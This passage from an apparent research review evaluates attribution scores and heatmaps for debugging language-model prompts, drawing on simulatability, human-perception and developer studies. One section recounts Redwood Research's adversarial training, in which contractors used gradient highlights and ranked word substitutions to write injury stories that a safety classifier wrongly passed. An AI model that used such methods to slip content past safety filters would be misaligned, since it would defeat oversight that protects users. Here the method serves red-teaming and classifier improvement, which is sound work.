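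The model's reasoning helped most, but much of that gain wasn't specific to the model. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama and by 18.2 points on average when predicting the other two models. It seems to have helped GPT-5-mini mainly with the questions and only partly with Llama's habits.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, looked into this problem with four language models that predicted the labels of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test texts, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. Yet with nothing but a description of the task and the names of the labels, the predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets. By the formula for simulation accuracy,

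$$0.7 = \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b, \qquad a \le 1 \;\Rightarrow\; b \ge 0.4$$

so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes without having seen a single prediction. They apparently solved the task themselves and went wrong in similar places. LIME scores added a statistically significant but small gain for one predictor, Qwen-3.5-9B. Two others showed a similar pattern, and for Llama 3.1 it reversed. Explanations made the clearest difference on a difficult task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Instructing a predictor to imitate the classifier generally made it worse.

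Replacing the label names with numbered ones such as "Class 0" is meant to make the predictor learn from the examples, but Poché and colleagues show that an explanation can then help just by revealing what the classes are. They added a sham explanation that only named the true class, for instance "surgeon" for "Class 0". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real concept-based method in the comparison. They recommend including such a sham in every test, using several predictors, and choosing tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from what it already knows. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations.

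Other researchers train a stand-in from scratch. A recent example is in a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The experiment itself is older: Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) first published it in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, and the models under study are BERT and its relative BART. For each explanation method, they trained one network to predict the original model's labels from texts with the explanation inserted, and another from the texts alone. The benefit of the explanation is the difference in their scores:

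$$\text{benefit} = F_1\big(A_E(x_E),\,y'\big) - F_1\big(A_0(x),\,y'\big)$$

Here $y'$ is the original model's label, $A_E$ is the network that reads the explained text $x_E$, $A_0$ is the network that reads the plain text $x$, and $F_1$ is a standard measure of accuracy. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another and whether evidence supports a claim. Sun and colleagues compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases, one from each part of the input. Phrase pairs helped the networks most, which fits Hong and Roth's result that single tokens carry too little context.

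In this design the network also receives explanations for the test texts. These highlights can encode the model's prediction because the choice of words depends on it, as in the case of the bird detector. Sun and colleagues consider the explanations safe because they contain only words from the input, but neural networks are good at picking up information encoded in the choice of words. For example, the detector that Cardozo and colleagues trained found traces of a spurious cue in heatmaps where people could see nothing unusual.

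An alternative is to use the scores only to guide the training of a student model, then measure how well the student performs. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) traces this method to Pruthi and colleagues. Hong and Roth tried both approaches. For the model's reasoning, the gains for GPT-5-mini and for a trained student produced similar rankings. For attribution scores, the rankings agreed only weakly or were reversed, so at least one of these stand-ins must be a poor guide to how much attribution helps human readers.

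An automated stand-in for human participants can show that a display contains information some reader could extract, and it can easily compare dozens of formats. But it cannot measure how much the display helps people, who tire, forget and interpret colours differently. Few studies compare the two directly. Im and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which automated agents and people gave similar results, with LIME helping both, but one of its tasks was an artificial problem with only two variables. The difference between agents and people no longer matters when an AI agent debugs the prompt itself, because the agent is then the one using the scores.

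## How people read highlighted words

A developer can misread the colours of a heatmap even when the scores behind them are right. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read these colours. Participants saw sentences with words in different shades of red and rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words was to the model. Their ratings followed the colour but also depended on factors such as the word's length.

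### What changes a reader's judgement

In the first experiment, 50 people recruited online each rated words in 150 short sentences from customer reviews. The instructions described a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative, but the highlight colours were random. Long words were as likely to be dark as short ones, so any consistent difference between the ratings of long and short words had to come from the readers.

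Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings. At the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger patch of colour behind a longer word. Words got lower ratings in longer sentences and when other words in the sentence were darker. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones, and ratings rose gradually during the session.

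Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking model, and then in English with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect.

| Property | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
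| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Point in the session | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |

Some of the shifts in the German experiment were large. One rating point corresponds to about 1.7 units on the statistical model's scale, on average. Writing a word entirely in capitals added 1.9 units, or roughly one point out of seven, though the standard error was half that size. An initial capital added about a quarter of a point. Time expressions such as "today" were rated about one point higher than punctuation marks of the same shade.

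One participant rated a red full stop 3, commenting that they saw no reason for it to be important. This person may have read the colour correctly but not believed it. A developer who does the same could miss a spurious cue such as "Posting" in the messages about religion. Underrating short words is also risky, since a single "not" can reverse an instruction. But the participants were laypeople, and developers who know how the scores work may read them more accurately.

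### The colour of the next word

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a word looks more important when the word next to it is dark. It used the same rating task on 150 sentences from Wikipedia. Of the 100 participants, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw SHAP scores from a fact-checking model. The analysis controlled for the properties in the table above, except positive or negative meaning, and distinguished words that form a phrase, such as "New York", from words that are only next to each other.

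When the colours were random, a word's importance rating shifted towards the colour of the word to its left if the two formed a phrase. A dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people read a phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words with each other.

The details are less certain than the general finding. Two of the three significant effects had p-values of 0.038 and 0.049. With SHAP scores, it was the right-hand neighbour in a phrase that affected the rating. Jacovi and colleagues present the study as proof that neighbouring words can influence readers in one common setting. Using new texts, they did confirm the effect of word length with both random and SHAP scores.

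It is also questionable whether tools should show scores word by word at all. In an example from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a film review contains the phrase "very little positive", and a reader who sees only "positive" highlighted would get the wrong idea.

### Bars and corrected colours

In the experiment with Integrated Gradients, each participant saw 50 sentences with an ordinary heatmap, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar chart. The correction used the ratings from the first experiment to predict how important a word would seem. If $u$ is the predicted impression, $s$ the word's score, $s'$ the shade on the screen and $x$ the word's other properties, the bias is

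$$b = u(s', x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ describes a neutral reference word. The software lightens words with a positive bias and darkens those with a negative one. It goes through the sentence many times, because changing one word's shade can alter the rank of the others.

The bars were in an area separate from the text, so a long word got no more colour than a short one. The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length. The corrected colours did not, and they produced a different bias that was just as strong. The corrected colours flattened the upward drift in ratings over the session, but this drift was not statistically significant with the ordinary heatmap in that experiment, so there may have been little to correct. Most of the other biases remained with both displays. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to stop people from comparing words with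 each other, since each bar has a fixed top and bottom, but the effect of rank persisted.

People may not like the display they read most accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each, with highlights based on a transformer's attention weights. For systematic reviews, the experts rated background colour 2.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and bars 1.8. Bars also caused the most frustration, and having no highlights caused the least. The sample was tiny, and these bars lay directly under the words, where they may be harder to read than in a separate chart.

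### When helpful highlights mislead

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared highlights from attribution methods with highlights made by people. They had 40 people answer questions about short encyclopedia passages and explain their answers, either by highlighting words in the passage (74 explanations) or by writing a text (82 explanations). Most of the written explanations just copied or paraphrased the relevant sentence. The researchers also applied Integrated Gradients and a version of LRP to a BERT model that answered the same kind of question, and the resulting highlights overlapped with the human ones by only about 20%.

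Another 136 people then judged whether answers were correct. Each saw four correct and four incorrect answers with one type of explanation, drawn from a selection of the human and machine explanations. They believed all the answers and explanations came from an AI. The highlights and the written explanations used different questions, so each had its own control group.

| Explanation | Answers judged correctly |
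|---|---|
| *Highlights* | |
| None | 79% |
| Integrated Gradients | 81% |
| LRP | 73% |
| Made by people | 72% |
| Only the answer marked | 72% |
| *Written explanations* | |
| None | 73% |
| Written by people | 77% |
| Written by ChatGPT | 68% |
| Sentence from the passage | 68% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and each group had only about 15 people. Participants rated human highlights clearly more helpful than machine ones, by 1.2 points out of 5 compared with Integrated Gradients. But human highlights did not make them more accurate, and the participants who saw the highlights rated least helpful were the most accurate. Pafla and colleagues speculate that people who got little help from the highlights checked the answers more carefully.

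Participants who found the explanations more helpful judged fewer answers correctly ($r = -0.26$), as did those who trusted the AI more ($r = -0.38$). This is partly a result of the study's design, since half of the answers were wrong and anyone who accepted them all would have scored 50%. Participants rejected only 5% of the correct answers but accepted 48% of the incorrect ones.

One question, about which title Genghis Khan received after his death, shows how highlights can make a wrong answer look right. The passage gives the title as Khagan, but BERT answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty". The LRP highlights included "posthumously declared", just before the wrong answer. These words match the question, so a hurried reader could take them as confirmation of the answer. The highlights may well have accurately shown what misled BERT, but a reader needs different information to judge whether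 the answer is true.

Pafla and colleagues also warn that people judge highlights by whether they would have marked the same words, and admit that they did this themselves when preparing the study. In Hase and Bansal's earlier study, participants' ratings of an explanation hardly predicted whether it helped.

A randomised experiment in *HoT* (2025) suggests that highlights can cause these mistakes, which correlations can't show. In the experiment, 63 students had two minutes to judge whether a language model's answer was correct. Some saw answers in which the model had highlighted the key facts, and others saw the same answers without highlights. Students who saw highlights took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 for the others. They judged 84% of correct answers correctly, compared with 79% without highlights, but only 55% of incorrect answers, compared with 72%. The drop on incorrect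 answers is large relative to the variation in the data, but the gain on correct answers could be due to chance. The model added these highlights itself, so they are not attribution scores, but they look much the same to a reader.

The net effect of highlights on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If $r$ is the share of correct answers, $g$ the gain on these and $l$ the loss on incorrect answers, the change is

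$$\Delta = r\,g - (1-r)\,l$$

With the unrounded results from *HoT*, $g$ is 5.7 points and $l$ is 17.4 points, so highlights improve accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Many models are right that often, but developers who are debugging a model mostly look at cases where it is wrong.

Other supporting information has had mixed effects. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), showing the source passages raised people's trust in answers to factual and technical questions, although their trust did not always match the quality of the answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people were no less accurate overall with automated help than with only the source PDF, and that they accepted the fewest answers when using one of the automated tools.

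Developers repairing a failure usually know that the output is wrong. The danger for them is accepting a wrong diagnosis because the heatmap marks a line they already suspected. They are more like Pafla's participants when they use a heatmap to check a repair, as the developer of the restaurant feature did after adding a new principle.

### Showing scores over a long prompt

A prompt with thousands of tokens is too long to read token by token, so tools group tokens into words, sentences or larger parts. The simplest method adds up the scores. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*, define the importance of a component $C$, such as one worked example, as

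$$\text{imp}(C) = \sum_{k \in C} \text{imp}(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ are its tokens. The tool that Tenney and colleagues built also uses sums, whereas *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores within each sentence.

Summing token scores can rank passages differently from averaging them. Suppose a background paragraph has 40 tokens that score 0.02 each, and a short rule has 5 tokens that score 0.1 each. The paragraph has the higher sum, 0.8 against 0.5, but the rule has the higher average, 0.1 against 0.02. A developer who wants to know which passage contributed more in total needs the sum, while one looking for the most influential wording may prefer the average. If scores can be negative, a sum can also make an influential sentence look irrelevant, because a word at +0.5 and another at −0.5 add up to zero.

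Summing also exaggerates long segments visually. If $n$ tokens each score $c$, summing gives the whole segment a shade of $nc$ over an area proportional to $n$, so the total colour is proportional to $n^2c$. Averaging gives the same area a shade of $c$, so the total is proportional to $nc$, the sum of the scores. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments look more important than their scores imply, though they saw no major problem in their own examples. Readers may not simply add up colour, since in Schuff's first experiment the effect of word length reversed beyond eight letters. These experiments did not test sentences or paragraphs as single blocks.

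Ablating a whole segment at once is a more direct way for a developer to decide whether to delete it than summing or averaging its scores. The software library that Miglani and colleagues describe can do this by treating a group of tokens as one feature. The two redundant refund lines, for example, would score 1 as a group, although their separate ablation scores add up to 0.

The colour scale also matters, because readers compare words with each other. If a tool adjusts its scale to each prompt, the same score can look dark in one version and pale in the next. Developers should use the same scale for heatmaps from before and after an edit. Jacovi and colleagues did this across their sentences by dividing all SHAP scores by the largest one in the dataset. In a long prompt, however, one token with an extreme score can then make the rest look pale, and some of Schuff's participants treated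 very light colours as no colour. Printing the scores next to the darkest segments would help with both problems.

Some displays show only the highest scores. Pafla and colleagues highlighted the top 15 words, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* marks the top 10% of tokens in its examples. This makes a short text easier to read, but a 10% cutoff marks 200 tokens in a 2,000-token prompt, even if only one of them matters.

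### Is the display at fault, or the scores?

Schuff's colours were random and did not represent any model, so the errors people made in reading them came from the display. A tool can fix such errors without computing anything new, as the bars did for the errors caused by word length. LIME failed for a different reason in the hotel-review experiment. People followed the highlights, but the highlights apparently marked the wrong words, so a better colour scale would not have helped.

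A developer can check both the display and the scores. If the segments that look most important are not the ones with the highest numbers, the display is misleading. If the numbers match the colours but removing the top segment hardly changes the target, the scores are poor at predicting what that edit does, perhaps because another part of the prompt has the same effect. Even if both checks pass, the mistake may be next to the highlighted text, as in the restaurant prompt.

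It makes sense to check the scores before improving the display, because clearer highlights on the wrong passage could make a developer more confident in the wrong fix.

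## Studies of developers and testers at work

A direct test would compare how well developers repair misbehaving models with and without attribution scores. Even the closest studies did not fully do this. In one, people repaired models and the researchers measured the result. Another timed testers as they searched for failures. Most of the others recorded only what people thought of the scores.

### Switching off parts of a classifier

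In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had online workers look at what a text classifier had learned and switch off whatever seemed irrelevant to its task. The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which scan a text for short phrases. Each network reduced a text to 30 numbers, called features, and a final layer turned these into class probabilities.

Attribution served to show what each feature responded to. The researchers ran LRP on every training text with the feature's value as the target, instead of the network's prediction, and collected the phrases that activated the feature in a word cloud. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then chose the class that each cloud fitted, if any. If the majority disagreed with the way the network used the feature, the researchers disabled it:

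$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big)$$

Here $f$ is the list of features, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the final layer. $Q$ is a mask of ones with a column of zeros for each disabled feature, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They then retrained the final layer on the original data.

A preliminary experiment on restaurant reviews tested whether workers could judge features. Disabling the ten features that workers rated highest lowered the F1 score from 0.73 to 0.68, while disabling the ten they rated lowest raised it to 0.74. The table shows the results when workers chose which features to disable in networks with known problems. The gaps measure how far the error rates for texts about men and texts about women are from the overall rate, so lower is better.

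| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity or atheism, newsgroup messages | F1 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Same networks, web pages | F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Surgeon or nurse, short biographies | F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 |
| | Gap in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| | Gap in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Abusive or not, Twitter posts | F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 |
| | Gap in false positives | 0.232 | 0.303 |
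| | Gap in false negatives | 0.212 | 0.220 |

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used the newsgroup messages in which Ribeiro and colleagues had found the cue "Posting". They removed the headers, but their networks learned people's names instead, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. Workers disabled about 14 of the 30 features on average. The networks became slightly worse on newsgroup messages, where the names still predict the class, and clearly better on web pages, where they don't. This is the most direct evidence in this section that people improved a model after looking at attributions.

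Workers' choices narrowed both gaps considerably for the biographies but increased bias for the abusive posts. The networks for that task tended to classify harmless texts about women as abusive, and many of their features responded to abusive phrases that mentioned women. Workers kept these features because they recognised the phrases as abusive. One annotator then disabled every feature whose cloud contained gendered words, 18 of 30 on average. This reduced the gaps to 0.205 and 0.184, but F1 fell to 0.743. The clouds had shown what the features detected, but it was difficult to decide what to do with a feature that was partly useful and partly harmful.

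The study compared the edited networks only with the unedited ones, so it is unknown whether deleting names from the training texts would have worked better. The attribution method may also have contributed little. In this kind of network, each feature takes its value from a single phrase, and the researchers note that reading off that phrase gives the same result as LRP. They also tried LSTMs, where the explanations depended more on LRP. With LSTMs on restaurant reviews, disabling the ten middle-ranked features did more damage than disabling the ten that workers had rated best, perhaps because the word clouds misrepresented what the features did.

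The method would be laborious on larger models. BERT has 768 features before its final layer, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling whole attention heads instead of individual features. Someone who uses a language model through a commercial service and can edit only the prompt cannot disable either.

People had previously used attributions to repair classifiers one prediction at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to look at LIME explanations and remove irrelevant words from the training data over three rounds. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues preferred to summarise the whole model because a series of local corrections can make the model worse overall. Arora's hotel-review experiment also supports this approach, since a list of words describing the whole model helped people more than heatmaps did.

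### Thirteen minutes instead of twenty

Testers often need to find failures before anyone can fix them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, timed this search at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had trained a classifier to filter out any continuation from a story generator in which a character was injured. Contractors tried to write passages in which someone got hurt but which the classifier rated as safe.

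Some contractors used a tool with two additional functions. It highlighted in yellow the tokens most likely to affect the classifier's output, as scored by gradient norm. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool also listed plausible replacements from another language model, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's injury score. The table gives the average minutes per successful passage, with 95% intervals.

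| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After training on contractors' passages | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool cut the time contractors spent on the task by about 35% for the original classifier and 41% for the improved one. Contractors also found the task much more frustrating without it. These are large effects on real work, and the comparison group could also write and check passages.

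However, contractors always got the highlights and the replacements together. Let $T$ be the average time under each condition. The saving on the original classifier then splits into two parts:

$$20 - 13 = \big(T_{\text{none}} - T_{\text{list}}\big) + \big(T_{\text{list}} - T_{\text{both}}\big)$$

The last bracket is what the highlights add for someone who already has the list of replacements. It could be most of the seven minutes, zero, or negative if the highlights are distracting. Ziegler and colleagues had no group with only the list, which they would have needed to measure this, and they introduce the experiment as a test of the substitution tool. The list seems the more likely source of the gain, because it ranks specific edits by their effect, whereas the highlights only suggest where to click. A person who wants to disguise an injury can also guess that the words for the injury matter.

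The task also suits gradients better than most debugging does. Contractors made small changes to a text to lower one number, and saw the new value after each attempt. A developer whose model gives bad restaurant advice has no such number and may need to rewrite a whole paragraph.

The passages led to a repair, though the classifier still had failures. Ziegler and colleagues trained it on nearly 5,000 passages from the tool, along with others that contractors had written by hand or GPT-3 had paraphrased. As the table shows, finding a new failure then took about twice as long, and the classifier did no worse on ordinary stories. In this case the tool helped people collect training examples, and nobody had to work out why the classifier made its mistakes.

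### A copied error and a wrong sum

The case studies by Tenney and colleagues are closer to the everyday work of writing prompts, but they include no measurements. They describe an imaginary developer using real models from Google's open Gemma family.

In the restaurant case, the heatmap narrowed the search to one worked example, and the developer then found the copied recommendation by reading.

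In the arithmetic case, the prompt came from a standard set of school mathematics problems, in a version that presents the reasoning as questions and answers. The developer expected the model to do at least as well with this version as with the usual one, but it got the calculation wrong. The developer suspected that the calculation notes in the prompt were causing the error and removed them. A second heatmap then showed darker colours on the relevant numbers, but the result was still wrong. The developer concluded that the model was poor at arithmetic and might need a calculator.

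The developer could have removed the notes and rerun the model without a heatmap, and the answer would have been just as wrong. If the developer had relied on the second heatmap instead of the answer, the fault would have seemed fixed.

Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most such methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and describe the scores as useful heuristics for finding what is likely to matter. Both cases fit that description. Tenney and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Ashtari and colleagues in which people could make sense of the scores while working on a task. But the case studies had no participants or control group, and the toolmakers picked the examples, so they don't show how often a developer would look at a heatmap and learn nothing.

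### One score per requirement

Developers who have a language model write code usually give it several requirements, and may want to know which of them influenced the result. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for this called FeatureSHAP. A language model first splits the prompt into meaningful parts, such as the main task, a special case and the required output. FeatureSHAP then deletes various combinations of parts, has the model write the code again each time, and compares the new programs with the original. It uses the similarities to estimate a Shapley value for each part.

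The tool works with commercial models that return no probabilities because it needs only the model's text output. Using larger parts reduces the computation, since 200 tokens allow $2^{200}$ combinations and eight parts allow only 256. For a code-writing prompt, the calculation took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002 with GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for a similar method that scores single tokens.

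The scores measure how similar the code stays to the original program when part of the prompt is deleted, whether or not that program works. If the requirement "ignore upper and lower case" scores highly, deleting it changes the code, but the code may still handle capitals incorrectly. Vitale and colleagues point out that a low score could mean either that the model overlooked the requirement or that it met the requirement and would have done so without being asked. A developer can check whether the program meets the requirement by running it on a word with capitals.

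To test the scores, the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and checked that it received almost none of the total score. In a harder version, they inserted a requirement from a different prompt. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. The table shows the inserted text's average share of the total score, as a range across four code-writing models.

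| Source of the scores | Nonsense sentence | Requirement from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010–0.029 | 0.009–0.025 |
| Token-level Shapley values, added up | 0.044–0.102 | 0.067–0.107 |
| GPT-5-mini's own estimate | not tested | 0.014–0.028 |
| Random | 0.161–0.180 | 0.146–0.170 |

FeatureSHAP did well, but the selection of cases made the test easier. Write $M(i)$ for the model's output on the original prompt $i$, and $M(i+e)$ for its output with the extra text $e$. Every case that the researchers kept satisfies

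$$M(i+e) = M(i)$$

Deleting $e$ from the longer prompt restores the original prompt, which produces the same output. Removing only the extra text therefore has no effect by design, and a method can only go wrong on combinations where other parts are missing too.

GPT-5-mini did about as well in the harder version of the test by reading the prompt and the program and estimating the importance of each part, so one can evidently spot a stray requirement without running any experiment on the model. A method that always gave the entire score to the first sentence of the prompt would also pass most of the time. The test therefore shows that FeatureSHAP rarely gives a stray requirement a high score, but not that it divides the rest of the score correctly. Vitale and colleagues consider low scores for irrelevant text necessary but not sufficient, and turned to people to assess the rest.

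In one study, researchers surveyed 37 people from their academic network. Of these, 18 were doctoral students, 8 were master's students and 7 worked in industry, though the paper calls them practitioners. Each person looked at six examples with highlighted parts and rated from 1 to 5 whether the highlights marked the most important parts, helped them understand the output, and would help them decide whether to accept, change or reject it. The median rating was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, but the median for faithfulness was 3 on one example.

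Participants couldn't know what the model had relied on, so their faithfulness ratings show only whether the highlights matched their own idea of what mattered. Their usefulness ratings are predictions about what they would do. One participant noticed that the highlights stressed other parts of the request more than the part about regular expressions, and planned to reword the prompt. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but neglected the others. Either could be right, but nobody in the survey changed a prompt or repaired a program.

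### Letting people choose the segments

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group words themselves and calculates a SHAP score for each group. In its worked example, also about restaurants, a model correctly advises a customer who dislikes raw meat not to go to a restaurant that serves only steak tartare, and a developer wants to know whether it gave that advice for the right reasons. Scores for whole sentences are too coarse to show this, so the developer separates phrases such as "signature and only dish" and recalculates.

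The tool also draws a curve showing how the model's answer changes as groups are deleted, starting with the highest-scoring. In the example, a measure of fidelity based on such curves rose from 0.77 to 0.96 with the finer groups. Checking fidelity this way gives users some protection against regrouping words until the heatmap matches their expectations. But the model's answer was correct from the start, so the example contains no fault to fix.

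Ten people, six of whom had experience with machine learning, used the tool to create explanations for five kinds of task, one of them modelled on Tenney and colleagues' prompt-debugging example. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users gave the tool 5.8 for helping them understand the language model, and the novices gave it 6.3. But the experienced users averaged 4.0, which is neutral, when asked whether they would like to use it frequently, and the novices averaged 3.3.

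Four experts then compared these human-made explanations with those from two automatic methods and picked the most helpful of each set of three. They chose the human-made ones 64% of the time overall and 50% of the time on the prompt-debugging task, where they chose one of the automatic methods the other half of the time. With only four judges and ten sets each, the figures for single tasks are weak evidence. The overall preference suggests that people like segments that match the way they read. Vitale and colleagues made the same assumption when they scored whole requirements.

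### What developers use instead

Interviews can show whether developers choose such tools when no researcher provides them. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google who worked with the data for training and testing language models. All ten looked through examples in spreadsheets, and most also wrote their own code. One said, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle." Only two mentioned graphical tools for exploring data or interpreting models.

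Lack of access is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because Google develops the Learning Interpretability Tool, on which Tenney and colleagues built their heatmaps. Participants praised spreadsheets for being quick, easy to learn and easy to share, including with directors and lawyers. They knew that looking at a few examples invites confirmation bias, and some assumed that other people used more sophisticated methods. The toolmakers among them thought the field was changing too fast for anyone to settle on new tools. However, the interviews were about datasets, and someone debugging a single prompt may work differently.

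For *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, Nelen (2024) interviewed six data scientists at the publisher Elsevier who built products with language models. Some had used SHAP or similar scores on older kinds of model, but none used explanations in their work with language models. They had trouble keeping up with new methods and doubted that explanations would solve their main problems. They cared most about accuracy and cost, and one said there was "no real demand from stakeholders" for explanations. They often used commercial models, which give no access to the internals that gradient methods need.

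Yet they described the problems that attribution is supposed to solve. Small changes to a prompt could produce very different outputs, and they found it hard to tell from a list of errors what to change. Several thought that well-implemented explanations might help.

Nelen then built a tool that displays the model's certainty about each token, attribution scores for tokens, and contrastive attributions. Nine data scientists used it to judge whether a model's answers were fair, in guided sessions of about 25 minutes. They generally agreed that the displays helped them understand how the model worked, and eight thought the tool would be useful for analysing errors and improving prompts. But they rated all three displays poorly for showing how accurate the model was.

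A better version of the tool could fix some of the complaints. The contrastive scores covered only the first token of the answer, which was often not the one people wanted to ask about, and several people wanted numbers as well as colours. Nelen went further, concluding that the explanations did not give the data scientists what they needed to make the model more accurate, and that the study had not shown they were worth the trouble of hosting an open model. This conclusion also rests on opinions, since nobody in the sessions had to improve a model, but it carries some weight because Nelen built the tool and its users liked it.

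### The missing trial

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled trial in which developers repaired prompts with and without attribution scores. Toolmakers and researchers still recommend using the scores to repair prompts. Tan and colleagues, for example, propose that developers use heatmaps to find the tokens that led to a wrong answer, then rewrite that part of the prompt. They expect this to make prompt engineering much more efficient, but they did not test it with developers.

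Such a trial is feasible, because researchers have run similar ones for other debugging aids. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) includes a study of 21 developers who worked on faults from real software projects, such as a mistake in the code that controls which earlier tokens a model can use. Each developer worked under two conditions, and the researchers varied which faults appeared in each. They counted a repair as correct if it matched the fix for the original fault. The tool diagnoses errors in a model's code and does not score prompts, but the study design would also work for testing attribution scores.

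An experiment on ordinary programming shows why the trial should count repairs. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), people tried to fix faulty Python programs using either the standard error messages or versions that a language model had rewritten to be clearer. They preferred the rewritten messages, but did not reliably fix more programs, work faster or need fewer attempts. The surveys of FeatureSHAP and CafGa would look just as favourable if developers liked attribution scores but did not reliably fix more faults with them.

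The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that a share $p_0$ of repairs succeeds without scores and a share $p_1$ with them. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

independent attempts. If scores raised the success rate from 60% to 80%, that would be about 80 attempts per group, and for a rise from 60% to 70% it would be about 350. Researchers could manage with fewer developers if each one repaired several prompts under both conditions, as in the study of transformer faults. They would also need prompts too long to check simply by rereading them.

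## Attribution applied to real failures of current models

Developers mostly face failures that nobody planted. Tan and colleagues collected 926 of these by running small open Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks, and examined how often contrastive attribution could explain them. It could usually explain broken instructions, misused tools and faulty code, but could explain mathematical errors much less often. The method applied to only about a fifth of the failures, and nobody in the study used an explanation to repair anything.

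### Finding the wrong token and the right one

A failed answer may be hundreds of tokens long, but a contrastive attribution needs one wrong token $w$ and one right token $c$ that could have stood in its place. The target is the difference between their logits:

$$\Delta = z_w - z_c = h \cdot (u_w - u_c)$$

Here $h$ is the model's last internal state before the choice, and $u_w$ and $u_c$ are the fixed lists of numbers that turn this state into the two logits. Parts of the text with positive scores favoured the mistake, and those with negative scores favoured the right token.

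To find $w$, Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong. Four large language models each proposed a candidate, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%.

For $c$, they took the highest-ranked of the model's ten most likely tokens that would plausibly have led to a better answer. If none would, they consulted a larger model or chose a token themselves. They then required that replacing $w$ with $c$ return the answer to the correct path, and that $\Delta$ be above 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one.

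| Benchmark | Task | Model | Average prompt, in tokens | Failures | With a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent with tools | Qwen3-4B | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

These percentages correspond to about 196 usable cases, or 21% of the total. The team may have analysed fewer in detail, since an appendix lists 57 clean cases on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, compared with the roughly 145 implied by the table.

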